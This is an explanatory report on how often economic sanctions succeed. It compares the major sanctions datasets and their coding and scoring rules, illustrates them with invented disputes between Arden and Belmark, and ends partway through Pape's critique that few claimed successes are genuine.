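# How often economic sanctions win policy concessions, and what the record implies for US chip controls and AI talks with China

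## What economic sanctions are and which datasets count them

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more states place on trade, finance, aid or travel with another state, usually to press its government into changing a policy. Athens shut the traders of Megara out of its markets as early as 432 BC. The modern reputation of sanctions dates from the end of the First World War, when the American president Woodrow Wilson recommended them as a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that would remove the need for force. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, then gave collective sanctions a prominent place in its rules. Governments now use sanctions far more than they did then. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier.

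Political scientists and economists have estimated how often economic sanctions win concessions by collecting past cases, recording how each one ended and calculating a rate. Their results differ widely, partly because they chose different disputes to count. Their datasets are a natural starting point for judging newer measures, such as US export controls on advanced chips, and the chance that those controls bring China to negotiate on artificial intelligence.

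### The parts of an episode

An invented dispute between two states, Arden and Belmark, illustrates the vocabulary of sanctions. Arden arrests a journalist from Belmark. In March, Belmark's foreign minister calls for the journalist's release and warns that Belmark will stop buying fish from Arden on 1 June if the journalist is still in prison. Arden does nothing, and the ban takes effect. In September, Arden frees the journalist, and Belmark lifts the ban.

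Belmark is the sender, the state that threatens or imposes sanctions. Arden is the target, the state whose policy the sender wants to change. The journalist's release is the demand, the warning in March is the threat, and the fish ban is the sanction. When Arden frees the journalist, it makes a concession, a policy change in the direction the sender demanded. The events from March to September form one episode, or case, and count as one entry in a dataset. Researchers split the episode at 1 June into a threat stage and an imposition stage.

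A sender can also be a coalition or an international organisation. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) use "sender" only for the principal author of the campaign and mention its supporters separately. They define a sanction as the "deliberate, government-inspired withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations". "Customary" means the trade and finance that would probably have taken place without the dispute, whether or not a contract required it. The definition covers the March warning as well as the ban, but not a boycott that Belmark's shoppers start on their own, because no government is behind it.

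Purpose matters more in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014), under which a state imposes sanctions when it limits or ends economic relations with another to persuade it to change its policies. If Belmark bans Arden's fish only to protect its own fishing fleet, the ban is not a sanction by this definition. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues 2025) accepts a wider range of purposes, including punishment and responding to a breach of international norms. If the journalist dies in prison and Belmark then bans the fish in protest, Arden can no longer do what Belmark asked, but Yalcin and colleagues would still call the ban a sanction.

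### From famous failures to large datasets

Most research before the 1990s examined individual cases to explain why sanctions had failed. Johan Galtung wrote about Rhodesia in 1967. In 1973 George Baer published a study of the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy over Ethiopia, and Anna Schreiber published one of US measures against Cuba and the Dominican Republic. Morgan and colleagues point out that scholars of this period favoured cases that had become prominent because they dragged on without success. Sanctions normally end when the target gives way, so those that stay in the news for decades are mostly ones where the target has held out. Choosing prominent cases therefore biases scholars toward concluding that sanctions fail.

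Sanctions imposed quietly are easy to miss, even in a famous crisis. In 1956 the United States put financial pressure on Britain to pull its troops out of the Suez region, and Britain withdrew. Hufbauer and colleagues cite this as a case that involved hardly an official word.

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott began their project in 1982 and disputed the prevailing view that sanctions never work in a 1983 monograph. With Kimberly Ann Elliott, they published 103 cases in 1985 and 116 in 1990, a collection known as HSE after their initials. Barbara Oegg joined them for the third edition in 2007, which covers 174 cases and is known as HSEO.

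A longer list reduces the bias towards famous failures but doesn't remove it. The HSEO cases rest largely on earlier studies of individual episodes, and scholars tend to study the more prominent ones. HSEO concede that they probably missed many sanctions between second- and third-rank powers because they lacked documents in English. They may also have missed measures that major powers took in secret and threats that governments made in private and never carried out. Episode lengths also suggest a bias towards prominent cases. The average HSE episode lasts 6.4 years, compared with 2.43 years among cases with a known end in the dataset of Morgan and colleagues. Morgan and colleagues attribute the gap to their inclusion of threats and economic disputes and to their decision not to concentrate on high-profile cases.

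Threats of sanctions were the other large omission. Morgan, Bapat and colleagues explain in *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)* that they collected data on threats because a target that expects to yield may do so when threatened, so a study of imposed sanctions alone can miss the disputes in which sanctions were most effective.

### What each dataset admits

HSEO covers cases from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to the threat of sanctions against Ecuador after the coup of 2000. It includes episodes in which the sender pursued a foreign policy goal, meaning a change that it sought, openly or not, in the target's political behaviour. It excludes ordinary bargaining over trade, tax and finance, but includes Cold War disputes over property seized by foreign governments, because a political quarrel often lay behind the compensation claim. It also excludes most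 export controls that serve only to keep weapons and military supplies from a rival, but includes the Western controls on the Soviet bloc and China, which aimed to weaken whole economies. Only 11 of the 174 cases are threats that the sender never carried out. The United States is a sender, alone or with allies, in 109 of the cases.

HSEO contains 174 sanctions cases but 204 observations, because a case with several targets, goals or phases gets a separate entry for each. For example, the 1995 US sanctions against Ecuador and Peru are one case with two observations.

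The *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* (TIES) dataset, by Morgan and colleagues, is eight times as large, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Trade was the sole subject of 672 cases, nearly half. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars regard trade sanctions as a different phenomenon, but they included them because users can remove those cases.

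To find cases, the TIES compilers searched news archives and newspaper indexes for words such as "sanctions", "embargoes" and "asset freezes", wrote a summary of each candidate, and coded the variables from the summaries. This method favours disputes that the English-language press covered, although the compilers hired assistants with a range of languages to widen the search. The United States is the primary sender in just over 48 percent of TIES cases, compared with about 60 percent in HSE, and the compilers suspect that their sources account for part of the American share. They had meant to continue to 2010, but stopped at 2005 because information on recent cases was thinner and many had no outcome yet.

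Each TIES case has one target, so a single policy aimed at several countries can produce several cases. When the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, the coders entered two cases. Senders can share a case if they coordinate their efforts or make identical demands. In the early 2000s the United States threatened a long series of states to obtain treaties that would exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. That campaign accounts for 71 of the 186 TIES cases from 2000 to 2005 that did not concern trade. Treating those 71 as independent tests of economic pressure gives one American policy great weight.

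The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB) is the largest and most recent of the main collections. Its fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and does not include threats. Yalcin and colleagues identify a case by a distinct official document, such as a US executive order, or by media reports of sanctions. A government that increases pressure through several orders can therefore generate several cases. The compilers warn against reading a rise in the number of cases as an equal rise in economic impact. The total also grows as they find older sanctions they had missed. The first release had 729 cases and ended in 2016. The second had 1,101 and ended in 2019, but 306 of the added cases were sanctions from before 2016.

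Felbermayr and colleagues describe the GSDB as including the earlier datasets, HSEO and TIES among them. But the GSDB covers only imposed sanctions in force in 1950 or later, so it excludes the 567 threat-only cases in TIES and the HSEO episodes that ended before 1950. It also omits unofficial boycotts, which China has often used against its trading partners, so it is a poor guide to China's record as a sender.

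EUSANCT covers only threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations, from 1989 to 2015. Weber and Schneider's codebook, *EUSANCT Dataset* (2020), lists 326 cases, while the University of Konstanz's home page for the dataset, *EUSANCT*, lists 325. The compilers merged and updated TIES, HSE and a German collection called GIGA, and coded each sender separately within a case. None of the main datasets covers threats by all senders after 2005, or threats by any sender after 2015.

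The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) covers only targeted UN Security Council sanctions, which single out particular people, firms or sectors. It excludes comprehensive embargoes such as the one on Iraq in the 1990s. Its researchers distinguish three purposes: to coerce a change of behaviour, to constrain what a target can do, and to signal disapproval. They record whether a threat came before the first measures, but the dataset omits cases where a threat settled the matter before the Council imposed sanctions. *Academic Sanctions Databases*, an overview for researchers, gives the dataset's period as 1991 to 2013.

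| Dataset | Years | Size | Threats never carried out | Trade disputes | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSEO, by Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 174 cases, 204 observations | 11 | Left out, apart from some property disputes | Published case studies, officials' statements, press |
| TIES, by Morgan and colleagues | 1945–2005 | 1,412 cases | 567 | 672 trade-only cases | News archives and newspaper indexes |
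| GSDB Release 4, by Yalcin and colleagues | 1950–2023 | 1,547 cases | None | No separate objective for trade practices; measures under WTO rules left out | UN, US and EU documents, press, histories, earlier datasets |
| EUSANCT, by Weber and Schneider | 1989–2015 | 325 or 326 cases | Included | No category for trade practices | TIES, HSE, GIGA, news archive |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium | 1991–2013 | UN sanctions regimes, split into episodes | None | None among the listed objectives | Security Council resolutions, UN press releases, media |

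TIES would count the dispute between Arden and Belmark as one case, with both a threat and a sanction, if one of the newspapers searched had reported it. The GSDB would list a sanction that began in June. The dataset by Hufbauer and colleagues would probably omit the case because it is a dispute between two minor powers over a journalist. EUSANCT and the UN dataset would omit it because they don't cover sanctions imposed by Belmark. If Arden had freed the journalist in April, TIES would still include the threat, but the GSDB would have no entry.

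Some newer collections count other units. *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database* (Toohey and Wagner, 2025) covers 2008 to 2024 and includes a case when someone with a stake in it alleges economic coercion, without assessing whether the allegation is right. It therefore records accusations as well as policies. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) counts government decisions to restrict trade in goods and treats the whole group of governments that took a decision as the acting party. Neither collection can substitute for a list of episodes with demands and outcomes.

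### Borderline cases

The datasets differ most on tariff disputes. If Belmark says it will impose a tariff on Arden's fish unless Arden stops subsidising its fishing boats, TIES counts a case, because Belmark is using an economic threat to change Arden's policy. Hufbauer and colleagues exclude such disputes as ordinary commercial bargaining. Applying their rule to TIES would remove nearly half its cases.

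Suppose Belmark takes the dispute to the World Trade Organization, wins, and imposes the tariff after the WTO authorises it to retaliate. Morgan and colleagues code such retaliation as a sanction, reasoning that it aims to alter the offender's policy. Felbermayr and colleagues report that the GSDB leaves out sanctions that WTO rules legitimise. The same tariff would therefore appear in only one of the datasets, although both sets of compilers define sanctions partly by the aim of changing a target's policy.

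An aid cut with no stated demand is harder to classify. Suppose officers seize power in Arden, and Belmark suspends its aid without saying what would restore it. A TIES case needs a demand, but Morgan and colleagues accept a vague one, so the sender need only raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the behaviour it objects to. The aid cut would count if Belmark condemned the coup when announcing it, but not if Belmark blamed a tight budget.

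Hufbauer and colleagues are more willing to look beyond official accounts. They consult journalists and historians, and they assign goals that a sender never admitted, as with the US campaign against President Salvador Allende of Chile, which Washington at first concealed. This lets them catch covert pressure, but it means relying on judgement about motive. The GSDB definition requires only an intention to punish, so the aid cut can count without a demand, but the compilers take objectives from official documents. Felbermayr and colleagues caution that public statements may hide the real aim. The UN dataset handles the problem most explicitly. Its researchers record coercion only where a resolution makes a specific demand, such as an order to desist or to join talks. Otherwise, they can still record an attempt to constrain or to signal. This separation helps in calculating how often targets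 concede, since a target can concede only if it faces a demand.

The last difficulty is how to count laws that threaten every country. US law provides for yearly reviews of whether states traffic in drugs, sponsor terrorism or spread nuclear weapons, with sanctions for offenders, so in one sense the United States threatens every state all the time. Morgan and colleagues don't code it that way, because most states have no plans to do any of these things, and counting their good behaviour as a success for the law would vastly overstate the effectiveness of threats. They restrict TIES to threats that are explicit, identifiable and relevant to the state in question. Hufbauer and colleagues cover the laws in four policy summaries, on human rights, terrorism, narcotics and nuclear proliferation, which they keep outside the 174 cases, and they enter individual countries as separate cases. Both datasets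 could miss a state that quietly gave up a weapons programme because of the law.

### When a case begins and ends

In TIES, a case starts on the day the sender threatens sanctions or, if it made no threat first, imposes them. For sanctions under a standing law, the case starts when the law passes if the target is already in breach, and otherwise when the target first breaches it. For example, the Glenn Amendment of 1994 required the United States to penalise countries that tested nuclear weapons. The United States penalised India and Pakistan under it when they tested in 1998, and under the TIES rule those cases would start with the tests.

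The bar for a threat in TIES is low. An official's statement or the drafting of a bill is enough, and the coding manual has a category for threats by a single legislator. One member of Congress can therefore open a case in the dataset, just as a president's ultimatum can, although the coders record who spoke and how committed the sender seemed. Weber and Schneider set a higher bar in EUSANCT, where a threat counts as coming from the US legislature only if at least some part of the voting body debates or considers a formal resolution.

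A TIES case ends on the day the target changes its behaviour to the sender's satisfaction, the sender lifts the sanctions, or the sender clearly decides not to carry out a threat. Many threats lapse without a clear ending, and Morgan and colleagues close those cases one year after the last threat. If a sender threatens a target on 15 April 2001 and does not mention sanctions again within a year, the case ends on 15 April 2002, and another threat on 15 May 2002 starts a new case. A warning repeated every ten months therefore counts as one long case, while the same warning repeated every thirteen months counts as several short ones.

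The coders also have to decide whether a new complaint belongs to an existing case. If Belmark demands at the same time that Arden respect human rights and stop arming rebels, they count one case, but if it imposes sanctions over human rights and later threatens more over the rebels, they count two.

Hufbauer and colleagues date episodes more loosely. They start with the first official threat or the first sanction on record, whether or not the public knew of it, and stop when either side changes its policy significantly or the campaign fades out. They measure length in whole years, with a minimum of one, by subtracting the first calendar year from the last, so an episode from January 1981 to November 1983 counts as two years, although it lasted 34 months. Targeted Sanctions Consortium researchers generally begin a new episode when the Security Council passes a resolution that changes the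 type, target or purpose of the measures, so one war can produce several episodes even if the sanctions never lapse. Similarly, Hufbauer and colleagues keep the US embargo on Cuba as a single case but give it three observations: one for the attempt to restrain Cuba's military ventures abroad, and two for the attempt to change its government, before and after Soviet support ended.

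## What counts as success, and how the scoring rule changes the rate

After deciding where each episode begins and ends, a dataset's compilers need a rule for judging whether the sender won and another for episodes that have no result yet. These rules can change the success rate substantially even when the episodes stay the same. Morgan and colleagues calculate rates between 27 and 56 percent from a single set of 1,412 TIES cases.

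Two more invented disputes help compare the rules. In the prisoner dispute, Arden's rulers jail twenty opposition politicians, and Belmark suspends its aid and demands their release. Eight months later Arden frees twelve of them. Historians who have read Arden's cabinet minutes conclude that the loss of aid was a major reason, alongside a hunger strike. In the valley dispute, Arden's army occupies a valley belonging to Corrin, a third state. Belmark bans trade with Arden and demands that it withdraw. The ban does little harm, but a year later Corrin's army retakes the valley, and Belmark lifts the ban.

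### Result multiplied by contribution

Hufbauer and colleagues give each episode two scores from 1 to 4. The policy result gets a 1 if the sender failed, a 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, a 3 if the sender achieved part of its goals, and a 4 if it achieved them largely or entirely. The contribution of the sanctions gets a 1 if they made matters worse, a 2 if they did little or nothing, a 3 if they contributed substantially, and a 4 if they were decisive. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more, out of a possible 16, as a success.

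In the prisoner dispute, Belmark achieved part of its goal (3) and the aid cut contributed substantially (3), so the scores multiply to 9, which counts as a success. In the valley dispute, Belmark achieved everything it wanted (4) but the trade ban contributed little (2), so the scores multiply to 8, which counts as a failure.

A score of 9 or more requires at least a 3 on both scales, since the only possible products in that range are 9, 12 and 16. A case therefore counts as a success only if the sender achieved at least part of its goals and the sanctions contributed substantially. In every case with a score of 8, and in about a third of those with a 6, the sender got at least part of what it wanted but Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had played only a minor role. Those cases should count as successes when measuring how often targets end up doing what the sender asked, but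 not when measuring how often sanctions bring that about.

Two cases show how much depends on the contribution score. General Raul Cédras left power in Haiti, as the United States and the United Nations had demanded, so the result scores 4. But the sanctions had set off an exodus of desperate migrants, so Hufbauer and colleagues give them a 1 for contribution, and the product of 4 is a clear failure. The sanctions against South Africa over apartheid also score 4 for the result, but they score 3 for contribution, and the product of 12 counts as a success.

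The chapter on method defines a score of 9, the threshold for success, as a "substantial" contribution by sanctions to goals that the sender partly achieved. The conclusions call the same contribution "modest". The first wording matches the scale, but the second is a fair warning that a success may amount to little.

Both scores rest on judgement. Hufbauer and colleagues rely on the conclusions of scholars who studied each episode, which works best where at least two people have written about it. The contribution score has drawn the most criticism, and the political scientist Robert Pape later rejected most of the cases they counted as successes, disputing that sanctions had caused the outcomes.

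Another of their rules makes success harder to reach. When a sender has several goals, they emphasise the most ambitious one in each phase of the campaign. If Belmark had demanded both the prisoners' release and a free election, and Arden had only freed the same twelve people, the grade would depend mainly on the election, and the episode would probably count as a failure.

Hufbauer and colleagues also grade sanctions only as a means of coercion. Governments impose sanctions for other reasons, such as punishing a target, deterring imitators or satisfying voters at home. Hufbauer and colleagues score the measures against Cuba as a failure, but accept that they plainly demonstrated American resolve and punished the Cuban population. They also cite a statistical study by Petrescu (2007), which found that sanctions on one party to a military conflict modestly deterred that party and similar countries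 from new conflicts over the following five years. Sanctions they score as a failure may therefore still have prevented a war elsewhere.

Other scholars would change the standard. David Baldwin argued in 1985 for a broader definition of success, and Michael Malloy argued in 1990 that sanctions should be judged only by their immediate aim of denying goods, markets or finance. By Malloy's standard, a trade ban that stops the trade has worked, whatever the target does next. Hufbauer and colleagues reply that leaders regularly promise that sanctions will change an adversary's policies, so it is fair to judge sanctions by that promise. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium avoids this dispute by dividing UN measures into coercing, constraining and signalling. An arms embargo that leaves a militia short of weapons but unwilling to negotiate therefore need not count simply as a failure.

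Under the multiplication rule, 70 of the 204 observations in the 2007 edition are successes, or 34 percent. The 1990 edition had 40 successes in 115 cases, almost the same share. The overall rate also changed little from one period to the next after the Second World War, but the US success rate was less stable. The table gives successes out of all observations in each period, and its last column covers cases in which the United States had little or no help from other countries.

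| Period | All senders | United States, alone or with others | United States, with little or no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–44 | 7 of 16 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 3 |
| 1945–69 | 16 of 47 (34%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| 1970–89 | 23 of 75 (31%) | 13 of 54 (24%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| 1990–2000 | 24 of 66 (36%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

Subtracting the American cases from the total shows that senders other than the United States succeeded in 2 of 19 cases between 1945 and 1969, and in 10 of 21 between 1970 and 1989. This improvement offset the American decline and kept the overall rate level. The groups are small, so a few different verdicts would change their success rates noticeably.

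Hufbauer and colleagues attribute the decline in American success mainly to the country's shrinking share of the world economy. After 1945 the United States was the main source of finance for rebuilding other countries and sometimes the only supplier of critical goods, but by the 1970s its targets could often turn elsewhere. Washington also used financial measures less often, in more than 90 percent of episodes before 1973 but only two-thirds afterwards. Fear of Soviet gains also made it reluctant to press friendly governments hard, for example over human rights in El Salvador and Guatemala.

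### Ten outcomes and two settlement scores

The TIES coders assign each case one of ten outcomes, five for the threat stage and the same five for the imposition stage. The five are complete concession by the target, partial concession, negotiated settlement, stalemate, and the sender backing down. An eleventh code covers cases whose outcome the coders could not establish. They do not separately score how much sanctions contributed to the outcome.

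The prisoner dispute clearly fits one of the ten outcomes, partial acquiescence after sanctions. If Arden had freed the twelve prisoners in return for a new loan from Belmark, the coders would probably have recorded a negotiated settlement. The valley dispute is harder to code because none of the outcomes describes a target that a third country's army has driven out, so a coder would have to choose one that doesn't quite match. Coding it as complete acquiescence would make it a full success, whereas the multiplication rule counts it as a failure.

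Morgan and colleagues calculate a success rate in three ways. The strict definition counts only cases in which the target gave in, completely or in part. A looser one adds negotiated settlements. The third ignores the ten outcome codes and counts a success whenever the sender scores higher than the target on how well each came out of the dispute.

Each rate also has two versions, because 388 of the 1,412 cases are either ongoing or have an outcome the coders could not determine. One version counts those cases as failures, and the other leaves them out.

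| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives way, completely or in part | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target gives way, or the sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| Sender's settlement score is higher than the target's | 454 | 32.2% | 44.3% |

Differences within each column show the effect of the definition of success, and differences within each row show the effect of the missing cases. Counting the 192 negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate by about 14 points among all cases and 19 points among cases with a known outcome. Leaving out the 388 cases without a known outcome raises the strict rate by about 10 points. Together, the two choices account for the whole difference between 27 and 56 percent.

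Whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success depends on what the sender wanted. Morgan and colleagues point out that a settlement implies some concession by the sender too. It would therefore satisfy a government that mainly wanted a deal, but probably not one that wanted its opponent to back down. The looser definition, which counts settlements, is a better guide to how often economic pressure leads to an agreement, and the strict definition is a better guide to how often the target yields. Of the 576 cases, 262 ended at the threat stage, so neither rate describes imposed sanctions alone.

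The settlement scores rate how much each side got. The main text describes them as 1-to-10 ratings of the share of each side's goals that the outcome met, while the coding manual describes a scale from 0, the worst possible outcome, to 10, the best. They produce 454 successes, a total between the other two counts. The coders therefore did not place the sender ahead in at least 122 of the 576 cases that ended with a concession or a settlement, so a target can evidently concede and still do at least as well as the sender.

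### Agreement between coders

A success rate is only as reliable as the scores behind it, and one test of a score is whether a second person would give the same one. At each stage, the TIES team had two or more people do the same work on some cases and checked how closely they agreed. They agreed poorly on the settlement scores. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a case that one coder scores at 8 for the sender and 6 for the target, while another scores it at 4 and 3. They advise against using the sender's or the target's score alone, because an 8 from one coder may mean the same as a 4 from another.

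The two coders in the example do agree that the sender did better. One scores generously and the other harshly, but each applies the same standard to both sides, so the difference in standards doesn't change which side comes out ahead. Morgan and colleagues report very high agreement on which side did better. The 454 cases depend only on that comparison, so disagreement over exact scores distorts the rate much less than it would distort an average score.

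Comparing the two scores also has weaknesses. A dispute that ends badly for both sides, with the sender scoring 2 and the target 1, counts as a success although the sender got almost nothing. If the sender scores 7 and the target 8, the dispute does not count, even though the sender achieved most of its aims. When the scores are close, a small disagreement between coders can reverse the result.

High agreement also does not prove that coders are right, because coders who work from the same written summary will tend to share its errors. Hufbauer and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they combine the verdicts of scholars who used different sources and may have defined success differently.

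### A grade for each objective

The GSDB compilers grade objectives rather than whole cases. They sort the sender's stated objectives into nine categories, such as human rights, democracy or ending a war, and label each one as a total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or ongoing. Yalcin and colleagues, describing the first release, report up to three objectives per case.

The prisoner dispute would be a partial success on human rights. If Belmark had also demanded an election, that demand would get its own label under democracy, perhaps failure or ongoing. The same events would then produce two results, where Hufbauer and colleagues would probably record a single failure. In the valley dispute, Belmark's announcement that Arden had left would probably count as a total success for ending a territorial conflict, because the sanctions' contribution is not scored separately.

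Counting by objective gives more weight to sanctions with many stated aims. Felbermayr and colleagues' totals for the nine categories add up to 2,147 objectives, in a database of 1,547 cases. In any average over objectives, a sanction that Washington justifies by democracy, human rights and terrorism counts three times as much as an aid cut with one stated purpose.

The compilers base their labels on official statements or indirect confirmation in news releases, while Hufbauer and colleagues rely on historians and other outside scholars. Yalcin and colleagues acknowledge that the compilers' approach makes the assessments highly subjective and possibly biased, since governments often state their goals vaguely and may have reasons to claim a success they did not have. For example, a government that wants to drop a costly sanction can declare that it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues add that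 announcements ending sanctions after many years need particular care, because the sender's aims may have changed by then.

The GSDB team has given the press higher overall success rates than those of Hufbauer and colleagues. *Boycotts, Not Bombs* (Koeze 2022) reports that senders at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals, and fully achieved about 35 percent, in a version of the database with more than 1,100 cases. EXEL Magazine gives the team's success rate as 30 to 50 percent, which would fit if the lower end counts only complete successes and the upper end adds partial ones. The 35 percent and the 34 percent in the book by Hufbauer and colleagues measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. The GSDB figure counts fully achieved goals whatever the cause, while the older figure includes partly achieved goals, but only where sanctions made a substantial contribution.

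The GSDB papers also trace the success rate over time, but their accounts differ between releases. In 2020, Yalcin and colleagues reported of the first release that almost half of all sanctions before the mid-1960s failed and between 20 and 30 percent were total successes. The success rate then climbed until 1995 and fell sharply afterward. Two years later, in the paper on the third release, Yalcin and colleagues reported that the rate was low but rose until 2016, then fell sharply.

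They suggest that social and political unrest may explain the fall after 2016, and that governments may now impose some sanctions mainly to project power. Both could be true, but the rate also falls because sanctions from the last few years of any dataset have had little time to succeed. The 2020 account makes this point about its own figures, noting that many sanctions from the previous twenty years were ongoing and had no final classification.

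### Episodes without an outcome

Researchers can count an ongoing case as a failure, leave it out, or grade it on its results so far. Hufbauer and colleagues grade every case, including some sanctions from the 1990s that were still in force in 2007. They describe the effort to dismantle North Korea's nuclear programme as a failure "so far". An ongoing case without a concession therefore counts as a failure unless a later edition revises the grade.

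TIES has no outcome for 388 cases, either because the dispute was still running when the compilers stopped or because nobody had reported how it ended. Leaving these cases out gives a strict success rate of 37.5 percent, which is accurate only if they would have divided between success and failure in the same proportions as the other 1,024. The strict rate would be 55 percent if the target had given way in all 388 and 27 percent if it had given way in none, so the true rate by that definition must lie between those figures.

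The gaps are probably not random. Morgan and colleagues report that the cases for which they found no end date were typically low-profile economic disputes. Such disputes may end in quiet compromise more often than public confrontations do, or they may fade away, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

The problem is larger in the GSDB. Felbermayr and colleagues count about 600 sanctions still in force in 2023, so nearly two in five of the database's cases had no outcome. Yalcin and colleagues report that the share of ongoing sanctions in recent years is the highest on record, because governments add new sanctions much faster than they lift old ones.

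The effect of the scoring rule is easiest to see for human rights, the objective that senders state most often. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, about 40 percent of the 455 cases in that category are still in place, another 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure. The success rate is about 40 percent if ongoing cases count as failures and about 67 percent if they are excluded. Counting settlements as successes raises those rates to about 45 and 75 percent.

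A surge of new sanctions can lower the success rate even if sanctions work as well as ever, when unfinished cases are counted. Suppose a sender imposes ten sanctions a year, each of which lasts about five years and has an even chance of success. After ten years it has imposed 100, of which 50 have ended, 25 of them in success. The success rate is 25 percent of all cases and 50 percent of finished ones. If the sender had instead imposed thirty a year in the second half of the decade, there would be 200 cases with the same 25 successes. The rate would fall to 12.5 percent of all cases but remain 50 percent of finished ones.

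Something like this has happened in the GSDB. Yalcin and colleagues report that the number of active sanctions grew by 31 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. They entered 99 sanctions on Russia dating from late February to early May 2022, counted before they merged those imposed by the same sender in the same year. All of them concerned one war, and none had had time to produce a result.

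Leaving out unfinished cases gives a reliable success rate only if successes and failures take equally long to end, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. About 95 percent of the sanctions from the 2020s are still in place, according to Felbermayr and colleagues, so the finished ones are the few that ended quickly. If four of every five quick endings were concessions, the success rate would be 80 percent for finished cases but only 4 percent for all cases. Neither rate would be a good guide to how the remaining 95 percent will turn out.

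Governments also have little reason to announce that a sanction has failed, because they can leave it in force, especially when it costs them little. Felbermayr and colleagues find that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these cost them little, and the 2020 account of the GSDB by Yalcin and colleagues records almost no recent sanctions as unsuccessful. Many failed sanctions are therefore probably in the ongoing group, and a rate that omits that group is likely to be too high. Counting every ongoing case as a failure would make the rate too low. The measures against South Africa lasted for decades before apartheid ended, and under that rule a dataset ending in 1985 would have recorded them as a failure.

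Statisticians handle the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. They estimate the chance that each outcome occurs in a given year, rather than sorting cases into successes and failures, and they count the years that an unresolved case has lasted so far. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Caetano and co-authors that applies this method to the GSDB. It treats compliance by the target, including settlements, and capitulation by the sender as competing ways for a sanction to end. Compliance was more likely under financial and military sanctions than under trade sanctions, and capitulation was more likely under trade and travel sanctions.

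## Whether the sanctions caused the concession

When Arden frees twelve prisoners after losing Belmark's aid, a researcher can make three increasingly strong claims: that Arden conceded, that the loss of aid contributed to the concession, and that the loss of aid alone would have been enough. The release proves that Arden conceded, and the cabinet minutes are good evidence that the loss of aid contributed. Nothing in the story shows that it would have been enough, because the hunger strike was also putting pressure on Arden's rulers.

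The success rate of sanctions falls steeply as the test for whether they caused the concession gets stricter. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues find that the countries imposing sanctions achieved at least part of their goals in 54 percent of cases, whatever the reason. The rate drops to 34 percent when they count only the successes to which sanctions contributed substantially. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the successes in the 1990 edition, counted only those with no better explanation than sanctions, and put the rate below 5 percent.

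### Pape's argument

Pape, then at Dartmouth College, challenged growing confidence in sanctions that rested largely on the 1990 edition. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott had told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take one to two years. If sanctions could do that, governments had an alternative to war. Pape therefore asked how often sanctions achieve political goals on their own. He did not dispute that economic pressure helps in trade negotiations, and he left open whether it makes military force more effective.

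Pape defines economic sanctions narrowly, as reducing a country's trade to make it poorer and so push its government into changing its political behaviour. He excludes trade wars, in which a state wants better commercial terms, and economic warfare, which aims to weaken an enemy's military power. By this definition, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, while the same threat over copyright is part of a trade war. Pape separates the two because a government in a trade war picks the option that leaves it richer, whereas a government under sanctions already knows that yielding would make it richer and has to decide whether its political aim is worth the lost income.

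A genuine success must then pass three tests:

1. The target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded.
2. The sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed its behaviour.
3. No other explanation is more credible.

Most of the cases that fail do so on the third test, and Pape sets rules for applying it when force was also involved. If an army conquered the target, he credits the army, since a target that held out until defeat was evidently not yielding to economic pressure. If a coup removed the government, he credits sanctions only if the sender did not also encourage or equip the plotters more directly. If the target yielded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he credits the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. If the economic and military threats came within days of each other, he calls the case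 indeterminate unless such statements settle it.

### From forty successes to five

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | End of white rule in Rhodesia, 1979 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan's nuclear reprocessing, 1976 |
| Trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 | Chile's copper price, 1965 |
| Cause or concession unclear | 3 | Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia, 1949 |
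| Genuine success | 5 | South Korea's cancelled reprocessing plant, 1975 |

The 18 force cases comprise six military defeats, seven retreats under military threat and five foreign-sponsored coups. Rhodesia is the most important, because scholars had long cited it as proof that sanctions fail, until the end of white rule seemed to show that they had worked. Pape notes that the Rhodesian economy grew by almost 8 percent a year from 1967 to 1974, while sanctions were in force. The guerrilla force fighting the government grew from fewer than 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 in late 1979, with Soviet and Chinese aid and bases in Mozambique. On this account, the government gave way because it was losing the war.

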